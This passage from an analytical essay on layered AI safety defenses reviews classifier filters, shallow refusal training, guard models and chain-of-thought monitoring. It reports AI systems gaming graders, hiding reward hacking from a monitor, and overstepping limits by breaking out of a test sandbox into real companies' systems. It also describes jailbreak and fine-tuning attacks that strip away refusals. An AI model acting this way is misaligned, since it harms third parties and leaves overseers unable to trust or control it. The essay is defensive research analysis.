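Those figures show the value of having filters, but not the effect of training them. That effect is clearer in a comparison with a general model that received only instructions, and sometimes a few examples, for spotting dangerous requests. The trained filters let through fewer of the unfamiliar attacks than this model and caused fewer extra refusals, even though the team had built them on a cheaper model. At a fixed rate of false refusals, they also generally caught more attacks as the team added training data and more ways of rewording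 it. If training on known attacks had made the filters worse at handling unfamiliar ones, these results should have been the opposite.

However, only the attacks' techniques were unfamiliar. All of them asked the same ten questions about chemical weapons, the subject of the constitution, so the test does not show how the filters would handle a danger the rules did not cover. The training also increased refusals of harmless chemistry questions more than refusals overall.

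A miss rate can be misleading without the rate of false refusals. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype and found no universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The improved training method, with the same rules, cut refusals to about 1.74% and let through fewer of the testers' attacks. The prototype was therefore far from any limit at which reducing misses must increase false refusals. But the testers never attacked the improved version directly, so this comparison probably favors it.

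Later tests showed that this design could miss harm that was clear only from reading the request and answer together, because each filter saw only one of them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two filters with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. They then reduced the computation needed by checking all traffic with a smaller classifier, or with a probe on the model's activations, and passing on only suspicious exchanges. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

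| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per million attempts | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last system adds only about a thirtieth as much computation as the first. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the fairer comparison is with the 0.073% of their own version of the older design. The improvement in security is also less certain than it appears. Testers found only one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. They would have found about four at the first system's rate, so the difference could partly be luck. Expert testers outside the bounty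 program did find universal jailbreaks in the two-classifier version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Even so, the team repaired a known weakness without any visible loss elsewhere in the same field. The only sign of a hidden downside was that the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did when the researchers set both to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations. Two layers with the same average false refusal rate can therefore differ in how often they refuse harmless questions from biologists and chemists.

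### Safety training in the first few words

Trained refusal has a well-documented gap. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much safety training had changed the model's choice of each token. They took harmful requests with harmful answers already written, fed in the first $k-1$ tokens of each answer, and compared the trained model's probabilities for the next token with those of the untrained model:

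$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{trained}}(v)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{untrained}}(v)}.$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$, and $D_k$ is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. For both the Llama and Gemma families of open models, $D_k$ was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

Much of the models' safety depended on the opening words of their answers. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Llama-2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of these requests, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". When an answer began with a few tokens of harmful text, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

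Qi and colleagues say the gap exists because training leaves out responses that start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse after half a sentence. People don't write example answers like this. In reinforcement learning, the model soon learns to refuse at once, so it almost never produces the harmful openings after which it could learn to stop.

Training gives incomplete coverage because it mainly improves the first few tokens of an answer. After that, the trained model behaves much like the untrained one, which would have given a harmful answer to most of these requests.

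Later results support this reading by showing that developers can extend the coverage. When Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, the effect of safety training reached further into the answer, and the model often resisted several common attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed harmful answers about three times as strongly overall as a standard method. For the 20th to 100th tokens, its measure of suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. Suppression was stronger at virtually every position, whereas a model with only a fixed amount to distribute should have lost some at the first tokens.

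The model may not need to learn much that is new. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that as a harmful answer gets longer, the model's activations distinguish it more clearly from harmless text. The difference is easiest to detect after inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn. So the model already contains information that the answer is harmful, but ordinary safety training does not make it act on it late in an answer.

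Shallow training also makes refusal easy to remove. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 100 harmful examples, and after six updates its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. The biggest changes were again in the first few tokens. A HOT forest is similarly sensitive to the loss of a firebreak. But the protection the model lost had come from safety training, so this experiment does not show that the training made anything worse.

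### Guard models and harmless documents

Many AI products look up documents related to a user's question and attach them to it, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested whether attaching harmless documents changes the verdicts of guard models. They used three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two open OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which they instructed to act as guards.

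The researchers collected 6,795 harmful requests and paired each with the five Wikipedia passages that matched it best. Every guard judged each request with and without the passages. The flip rate is the share of requests for which the two verdicts differ. For the second half of the study, eight models, including the two GPT-oss models, wrote 54,179 answers, and the guards judged each answer with and without the passages.

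| | Average flip rate | Range across guards | Flips from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging requests | 10.9% | 3–24% | 72% |
| Judging answers | 8.4% | 5–15% | 64% of 150 checked by hand |

Every request was harmful, so the miss rate rose by the share of requests whose verdict flipped from harmful to safe, minus the share that flipped the other way. Llama Guard 4 flipped on 24% of requests, and about 90% of those flips were from harmful to safe, so its miss rate rose by about $0.24 \times (0.9 - 0.1)$, or 19 percentage points. The average rise across the five guards was 7.3 points.

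One document was enough to cause most of the flips. GPT-oss-20B, for example, changed 12.4% of its verdicts on answers when given one document and 15.5% when given eight. Random documents also caused flips, sometimes fewer than relevant ones and sometimes more. She et al. conclude that even a single irrelevant document disturbs the guards. That is likely, but they tested random documents only in sets of five.

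On 1,569 harmless requests, chosen because they tend to provoke false refusals, adding Wikipedia passages flipped the guards' verdicts about 14% of the time, and two thirds of those flips corrected a mistake. The passages thus seem to push verdicts towards "safe" whatever the request, much as a looser threshold would. A developer might offset this push by setting a stricter threshold for requests with documents attached, but the flips in the opposite direction would remain, since no single threshold can correct errors of both kinds.

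One comparison weakly suggests that tuning caused the problem. The GPT-oss models, which were not trained specifically as guards, flipped less often on requests than the Llama Guards, which were. But GPT-oss-20B flipped more often on answers than any other guard, and the two families also differ in size, age and design. The right test would compare each Llama Guard with the Llama model that Meta made it from.

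Until someone makes that comparison, incomplete coverage is the simpler explanation. Safety filters learn mostly from plain requests, and the requests in this study came with several paragraphs of encyclopedia text. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five guards a larger share of the remaining flips on requests was wrong. Letting GPT-oss-120B reason longer lowered its flip rate by only 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 on answers. The study did not test the most direct remedy, training the guards on requests with documents attached. If that removed the flips without increasing other errors, it would confirm that the guards had only lacked coverage.

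### Learning what the grader rewards

Adding examples may not help when the training itself teaches the wrong lesson. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, rather than what its developers intend. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

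Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a single training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other's reversed these preferences. Each copy then worked on a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke the promise.

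| Version | Grader described as rewarding task completion | Grader described as rewarding honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards task completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late version. The late version was more honest than the early one when honesty was rewarded and less honest when it wasn't, which looks like a clear case of a system becoming robust yet fragile.

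The growing dependence on the grader is better established than the decline in honesty. Both sets of documents made the early version much more honest than it was without them, probably because they mention honesty so often, so the 40% is too low to serve as its normal rate. But the dependence on the grader also appeared when the researchers used the same method on harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of coding tasks. Later versions favoured the grader's supposed preference more strongly over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

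Højmark and colleagues point out that more varied training might not remove this tendency, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's wishes also gets full marks on the new examples. Such a model could also do well in safety tests that it recognizes as tests. They cite earlier work in which safety training carried over less well when the model was more aware of being graded.

These results come closer to a true tradeoff than the gaps in refusal training do, because they compare the same model before and after more optimization. But the models were optimized to solve tasks and had not yet had the safety training that normally precedes release. The experiment shows that training can make good behavior depend on what a model predicts the grader will reward. It is not yet known whether safety training strengthens or weakens that dependence.

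### Training against a monitor

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can have another model, the monitor, read this text for signs of planned misbehavior. They may also be tempted to penalize the model in training whenever the monitor flags its reasoning.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning. The model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by exploiting weak tests instead of solving the problem, and it often stated this plan in its reasoning. Moderate training against the monitor improved the model's behavior. With more training, the model still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed its intention, so the monitor stopped catching it.

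This is the clearest case of optimization making a safety layer worse. The monitor caught the cheating before training and missed it afterwards, even though the developers had anticipated cheating. Training penalized reasoning that the monitor could recognize as cheating, so the model could avoid the penalty either by behaving honestly or by changing what it wrote. Scarce resources, which are the cause in the budget model, were not the cause here.

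Developers who never train against a monitor can still lose much of its value. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the ability to monitor a model by reading its reasoning may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Such monitoring works fairly well for now. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning caught more than monitors that saw only a model's actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

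But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The paper comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before release. The institute's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), bases this conclusion on its own tests and on findings reported by others. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have more control over what their reasoning shows when asked to change it.

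OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces these two abilities to different parts of development. Models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, and some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

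Most of this decline does not fit HOT's account, since it can happen without anyone tuning the monitor or training against it. The monitor relies on a property that earlier models happened to have, and developers are changing that property in pursuit of other goals. There may well be a different tradeoff here, between capability and oversight. A developer could stop using monitors in training, as Baker and colleagues' result suggests, and still find each new model harder to read than the last.

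### How to tell a tradeoff from a gap

An experiment could separate the two explanations by starting from one classifier and setting aside several families of attack that no version will see in training. The researchers would then prepare three versions:

- **Original**: no further training
- **Narrow**: trained on a fixed number of familiar attacks
- **Broad**: trained on the same number of attacks, drawn from many families but none of those set aside.

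Next, they would adjust each version's threshold until all three refuse the same share of harmless requests. Results from She and colleagues suggest they should do this separately for plain requests and for requests with documents attached. Otherwise, a version that had only become more lenient would seem to have lost skill.

If the narrow version misses more of the unseen attacks than the original, training on known attacks has made the classifier worse at catching new ones. Equal miss rates would point to incomplete coverage, and a lower rate to protection that carries over to new attacks. Comparing the narrow and broad versions shows whether the developer could have used the training budget better. Suppose the original misses 60% of unseen attacks, the narrow version 40% and the broad version 25%. Narrow training made the classifier safer, but the developer gave up another 15 percentage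 points of improvement by spending the whole budget on familiar attacks. Someone who tested only the narrow and broad versions might report that specialization had made the classifier fragile, even though the narrow version was better than the original at everything tested.

The experiment would need about 1,500 independent attacks on each version to have a good chance of detecting a rise in misses from 60% to 65%. Variants of one trick tend to succeed or fail together, so ten families of 150 variants each would provide much less information than 1,500 unrelated attacks. The researchers should also repeat the comparison with different amounts of training, since training can help in small amounts but do harm in large ones, as happened with OpenAI's monitor.

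Experiments on the models themselves also need a way of counting failures that plays no part in training. For programming tasks, this could be a hidden set of tests or a person who reads the finished code. If a monitor raises fewer alarms after training while the independent count stays the same, the model has learned to avoid the monitor. Researchers could also apply Højmark and colleagues' method just before and just after safety training. If safety training made a model's honesty depend more on what it believes the grader wants, the model would be safer under the expected grader and less safe under a different one, which is the tradeoff HOT predicts.

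## Rare severe failures in deployed AI, and what testing can rule out

The third premise is that the failures remaining after developers train and stack their safety layers are rare but severe. Rare failures are hard to study because most tests end without one. A developer who runs 10,000 tests without a failure learns something about how often the system fails, but nothing about how much harm a failure would do.

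### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each use, and a developer runs $n$ independent tests. The probability that every test passes is $(1-p)^n$. The developer can rule out any value of $p$ that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

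because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a ceiling with 95% confidence, and the true rate may be much lower or even zero.

If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% confidence upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.03%. At 100 million uses a day, that rate would still mean up to 30,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure, and might have to start the testing over after changing the model or a filter.

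Even this ceiling holds only if the tests are independent. If the 10,000 tests are rewordings of only 100 prompts, and all versions of a prompt pass or fail together, the ceiling is 3%.

The tests also have to resemble real use. Suppose 0.1% of real uses are of a kind the tests never include. All of those could fail, which would raise the ceiling to about 130,000 failures a day. Running more of the same tests could not bring the ceiling below 100,000.

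It is especially important for software that tests resemble the conditions of use. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software failures are systematic. Each has a particular cause, which only a change to the design or its surroundings can remove. Tests that never include that cause will not reveal the failure, however many the developer runs. Khlaaf recommends that developers define the operating conditions a system is meant for, as makers of self-driving cars do. General-purpose models have no such definition, so it is unclear what a representative set of tests would contain.

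Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations and acknowledges that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes several additions to fixed tests, including simulated deployment, monitoring during training and real use, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior.

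### Forecasting failures from the worst test cases

A test that records only "pass" or "fail" throws away information. A model that refuses a dangerous request today may answer it on the thousandth attempt, and some requests come much closer to succeeding than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to estimate failures that are too rare to show up in testing. Their method has four steps:

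1. For each test query, measure the elicitation probability $p$, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the harmful behavior. For one particular harmful answer, the model's own token probabilities give $p$ directly, so measuring a chance of one in a million doesn't take a million attempts.
2. Convert each $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
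4. Extend the line. The score that only one query in $n$ exceeds is $-(\ln n + b)/a$, which converts back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type.

On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. $-\ln p$ has then fallen by a third. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase, one query in 10,000 will exceed about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will exceed about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore produce no harmful answers even though the worst of 100,000 real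 queries would produce one in about every 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method, which fits a curve to the ten highest scores, on requests for instructions to make 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. They used two Claude models and the base models behind them. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

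These forecasts depend on the test queries and the real ones coming from the same distribution. That was true in the experiments because the researchers generated one large pool of queries and split it. The accuracy figures don't show how well the forecasts work when users change their habits or when attackers adapt, which the simulated attackers did not. Ten points on a line also can't reveal a separate group of much more dangerous queries, such as those using a universal jailbreak. The longest forecasts extrapolated by a factor of about 1,000, but going from 1,000 tests to 100 million uses requires a factor of 100,000.

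*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also estimates the risk of each query and then uses extreme value theory for queries nobody has tried. The probability that at least one of $n$ new queries has a risk above a threshold $\tau$ is

$$1 - \Pr(\text{risk} \le \tau)^n.$$

If one query in 10,000 is above the threshold, 10,000 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one. This calculation again treats the new queries as independent draws from the old distribution.

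In a more ambitious approach, the Alignment Research Center hopes to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure from a model's internal structure, without needing even one example of the failure (Winer, 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*). This would help with failures too rare to find by sampling. But the calculation would still need a description of the inputs the model will receive, and so far the method is only a research goal.

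### Four tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases and found three among 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers these three. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed.

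All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. The same outside company had built the exercises. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
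| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | No detailed analysis as of September |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Copied and deleted data at a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognized the company as real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, and entered a security company's systems | Argued that the internet was simulated and continued |
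| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually recognized it as real and stopped |

The models had their usual safety training, the exercises ran on infrastructure separate from Anthropic's sensitive systems, and the company reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. The classifiers and live monitoring that protect its public products were off, because the exercises were meant to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single safety layer, the configuration of the test environment.

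Turning off the classifiers, setting no limits on where the model could search, and leaving most transcripts unread all seemed safe because the environment was assumed to be sealed. That assumption was wrong, which undermined all three decisions. The instructions added to the problem, because a model that has been told it has no internet access has a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic now asks evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment.

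Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It revised this view in September, after rerunning the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence. In the reruns, clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and went ahead much less often when clues indicated that nobody had authorized the attack. The internal model continued in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

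### Rare on average, common in the wrong conditions

The three incidents found in July involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six runs came from the same exercise and hit the same company, so the failures were not randomly distributed. If they had been, a batch of 10,000 runs would have had about a 65% chance of containing none.

A separate case better shows how often this happens under the right conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately turned on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the permitted area. In that exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in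 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The simulation's rates are probably too high because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the models, and the models correctly believed the setting was simulated.

The failure was rare across all of Anthropic's tests mainly because the conditions for it were rare. The average failure rate hides this, just as a filter's average miss rate can hide its weakness against one unfamiliar attack. Before release, Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, so running more of its existing tests would not have helped find the failure.

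Anthropic checked which of its safety layers would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three, and flagged more than 40% of the models' turns in each transcript. The classifiers flag offensive hacking in general, which is also why evaluators can't leave them on during hacking exercises.

A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards did worse, flagging only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it relied on the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The model and the monitor therefore failed because of the same error. But hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not be a general solution. In the internal model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not described the harm in its reasoning.

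### Configuration error or optimized fragility

The immediate cause was an ordinary configuration error. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened in a properly sealed environment, which makes the open connection a flawed barrier. But the error is not a full explanation, because Mythos 5 also overstepped its limits in the British exercise, which had no such flaw.

Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) adds little to the explanation here. The arrangement does resemble a planted forest with a single firebreak, since it worked as long as the environment was sealed and was extremely sensitive to one gap. But HOT's tradeoff depends on protection being scarce, and the missing protections would have taken little effort. The setup was far from optimal, because someone could have checked the connection before each exercise and added a sentence saying which systems were off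 limits, without weakening any other protection.

Anthropic's earlier choice between two versions of Mythos 5 fits the theory better. Only one version was trained on some tasks designed to teach it boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the other version much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake.

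A later experiment measured the effect of more training on the boundary tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, a version from midway through training averaged 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and a copy given the extra training averaged 2.8. Mythos 5 had improved over the second half of its training, but optimizing for usability left it somewhat less robust than it could have been, a difference that the tests of the time barely detected.

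### Why METR thought the risk was low

In August, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* on the models it had used from February to July. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised a rating for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. If the traffic affected by this gap caused no serious harm, the classifiers cannot have been the reason.

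METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

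The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during the publication process.

If METR is right, the absence of catastrophes so far is weak evidence that the safety stack works. A model that can't cause a catastrophe will have a clean record whether the stack is good or bad, and that record doesn't show that the stack would work for a more capable model. The limits on capability may not last. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which the organization had much more access, concludes that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. METR also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold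 for automating AI research.

The *Risk Report* separates pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic judged severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely and the expected harm from the context-dependent kind low, but acknowledged that some context-dependent forms could be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The behavior in the four incidents also appeared only in certain contexts, though it was much milder than the catastrophes the *Risk Report* is about.

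Researchers have offered conflicting informal judgments about whether the worst outcomes would come from rare misbehavior. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, suggests that models which behave as intended on the vast majority of inputs could still leave a risk of existential catastrophe above 10%, because of what they do on the rest. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies in the same discussion that most of the risk probably comes from models that consistently pursue large unintended goals. If so, the worst failures would not be rare once such a model was in use, and the third premise would apply only to less severe failures.

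### Whether losses from AI incidents have heavy tails

The rule of three bounds how often a system fails, but the total harm also depends on how large the failures are. Suppose the share of incidents with a loss of at least $x$ falls as $x^{-a}$. A record ten times as long will then typically have a largest loss $10^{1/a}$ times as large. That is 100 times as large if $a = 1/2$, as in the wildfire records, and about 5 times as large if $a = 3/2$. If losses followed an exponential distribution, which has no heavy tail, the largest would typically increase by an amount only about 2.3 times the average loss. Developers who knew which of these applied would have some idea of how much larger future losses could be than past ones.

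In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) cite both heavy tails and sparse data as reasons to keep updating models of AI risk. But with sparse data, nobody can confirm that the tail is heavy. Existing collections of incidents may also record something other than losses. A progress report by METR (2026), for example, plots incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how deceptive it was. Those are useful measures of alignment, but an agent can far exceed its limits and do little damage, or make an honest mistake that costs millions.

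Anthropic disclosed four incidents, far too few to fit a power law. Even if someone could measure the loss from each and the losses did follow a power law, the 95% confidence interval for $a$ would run from about 0.27 to 2.2 times the estimate, so an estimate of 1 would be compatible with both wildfire slopes. With 100 incidents, the interval would narrow to about 0.8 to 1.2 times the estimate.

No adequate fit can come from these sources, so the claim that AI losses have heavy tails remains a reasonable guess. To test it, researchers would need a record with the following:

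- **Complete coverage**: every incident above a fixed size, including those that only the developer noticed
- **A common measure of loss**, such as money or the number of people harmed
- **Exposure**: how many times people used each system, with which model and which safety layers
- **A rule for counting**: whether, for example, the four Opus 4.7 runs that hit one company are one incident or four.

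Complete coverage would be the hardest to achieve. By late July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations affected by the first incidents, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so a record based on victims' reports would have missed both. Developers can at least search their own tests for incidents. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as severe. But the search covered only one kind of failure in internal tests and training, and a record of losses would also have to include what happens when customers use the models.

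## How safety layers should be designed

Developers have to design safety layers without a reliable record of rare losses. Several measures can help, some of them even against failures nobody has predicted.

### Different mechanisms before more of the same

Layers that work the same way tend to miss the same cases. A developer can reduce this common-cause failure by combining different mechanisms, such as fixed rules, AI judges and limits on permissions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, first applies fixed rules that forbid some actions and require approval for others. An AI classifier then judges the remaining actions.

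Yang measured the benefit by adding either a rule layer or another judge to groups of three AI judges. Depending on the group, the rule layer caught 17 to 28 of the harmful actions that the three judges had let through, while the fourth judge caught 0 to 13. These figures count a request for human review as a miss. If reviewers stop every action sent to them, the rule layer's advantage shrinks, because most groups of three judges then let through only five harmful actions.

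The drawbacks are that someone has to write and update the rules, and that each mechanism adds its own false refusals. The evidence is promising but narrow, since Yang compared text patterns with chat models and did not test other mechanisms, such as permission systems.

A human reviewer is another kind of safety layer. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, considers a laboratory researcher who notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that notices 70%. Together they would catch 94%. If fatigue cut the researcher's rate to 50%, the pair would still catch 85%. These figures assume that the two make unrelated mistakes, which Radpour argues for but does not measure. Radpour also warns that the benefit can disappear if people accept the AI's wrong answers without checking.

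### Measuring the assembled stack

To measure what each layer contributes, a developer can run the same inputs through every layer, including inputs that an earlier layer would have blocked, then test the full stack and retest it with one layer removed at a time. This can reveal a flaw in one layer that the others were masking, or layers that interfere with one another. These tests take more computing than testing each layer alone, and the developer has to repeat them after every important change.

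Such measurements easily go wrong, as Yang's tests show. For one judge, a different model version from the one requested answered 50 of 112 batches of test cases, and in 36 of those 50 the switch was visible only in the logged version number. Another judge raised alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions in one round of testing and 76 in another. The recorded version was the same in both rounds, but the instructions and the way the cases were delivered differed. Developers should therefore record the exact version behind every verdict and test layers under the conditions they will face in use. They should also decide beforehand whether a request for human review counts as a catch, since changing that rule reversed five of Yang's conclusions.

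There is a strong case for testing safety layers together, because separate tests have already given misleading results for both chat models and agents. But even a careful test covers only the inputs it includes.

### Withholding some failures from the builders

Builders tend to test for the failures they had in mind when they designed a layer. Before Cloudflare's outage of February 2026, its engineers had successfully tested the steps a customer would take to remove addresses. According to Tuber and Trumic, a background program caused the outage by changing customers' data on its own, a case the engineers had not tested.

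A separate team can reduce this problem by keeping whole families of attacks and malfunctions secret from the builders. Withholding only some examples from each family would be less useful, since the builders could still prepare for that family's general pattern. Keeping whole families secret tests how a layer performs against changed hazards and attackers who try something new.

The drawback of secrecy is that the builders can't train on the withheld cases. Repeated use also makes results on those cases less reliable. Suppose the builders submit 20 versions of a filter, each of which really misses 40% of such attacks, and the testers try 100 attacks on each. If the versions make unrelated errors, the lowest measured miss rate will typically be about 31%, through luck alone. The testers should therefore limit how often they report results and reserve some attack families for a final test.

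Clues in the test cases can also give away the answers. Yang's cases came with short human-written descriptions that often named the threat. On the collection unfamiliar to the rule layer, one judge missed seven harmful actions without the descriptions and none with them.

Yang's rule layer had a much higher miss rate on unfamiliar material, which is good evidence that withheld tests reveal weaknesses. There is less evidence that they predict failures after release. Someone still has to think of the withheld cases, so they won't include a failure that nobody expected.

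### Capping the cost of one failure

A developer can also limit the damage from a failure, whatever its cause. Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices from an account that never holds more than $50,000. Whether an attacker deceives the agent or the agent misreads an invoice, the company can't lose more than $50,000 before someone refills the account. The bank enforces the limit, so it holds even if every AI layer fails.

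Caps are especially valuable if losses have heavy tails. Suppose the smallest incident costs 1 unit and the share of incidents costing at least $x$ falls as $x^{-1/2}$, the slope in the wildfire records. If a cap limits every loss to $L$, the average loss is

$$1 + \int_1^L x^{-1/2}\,dx = 2\sqrt{L} - 1.$$

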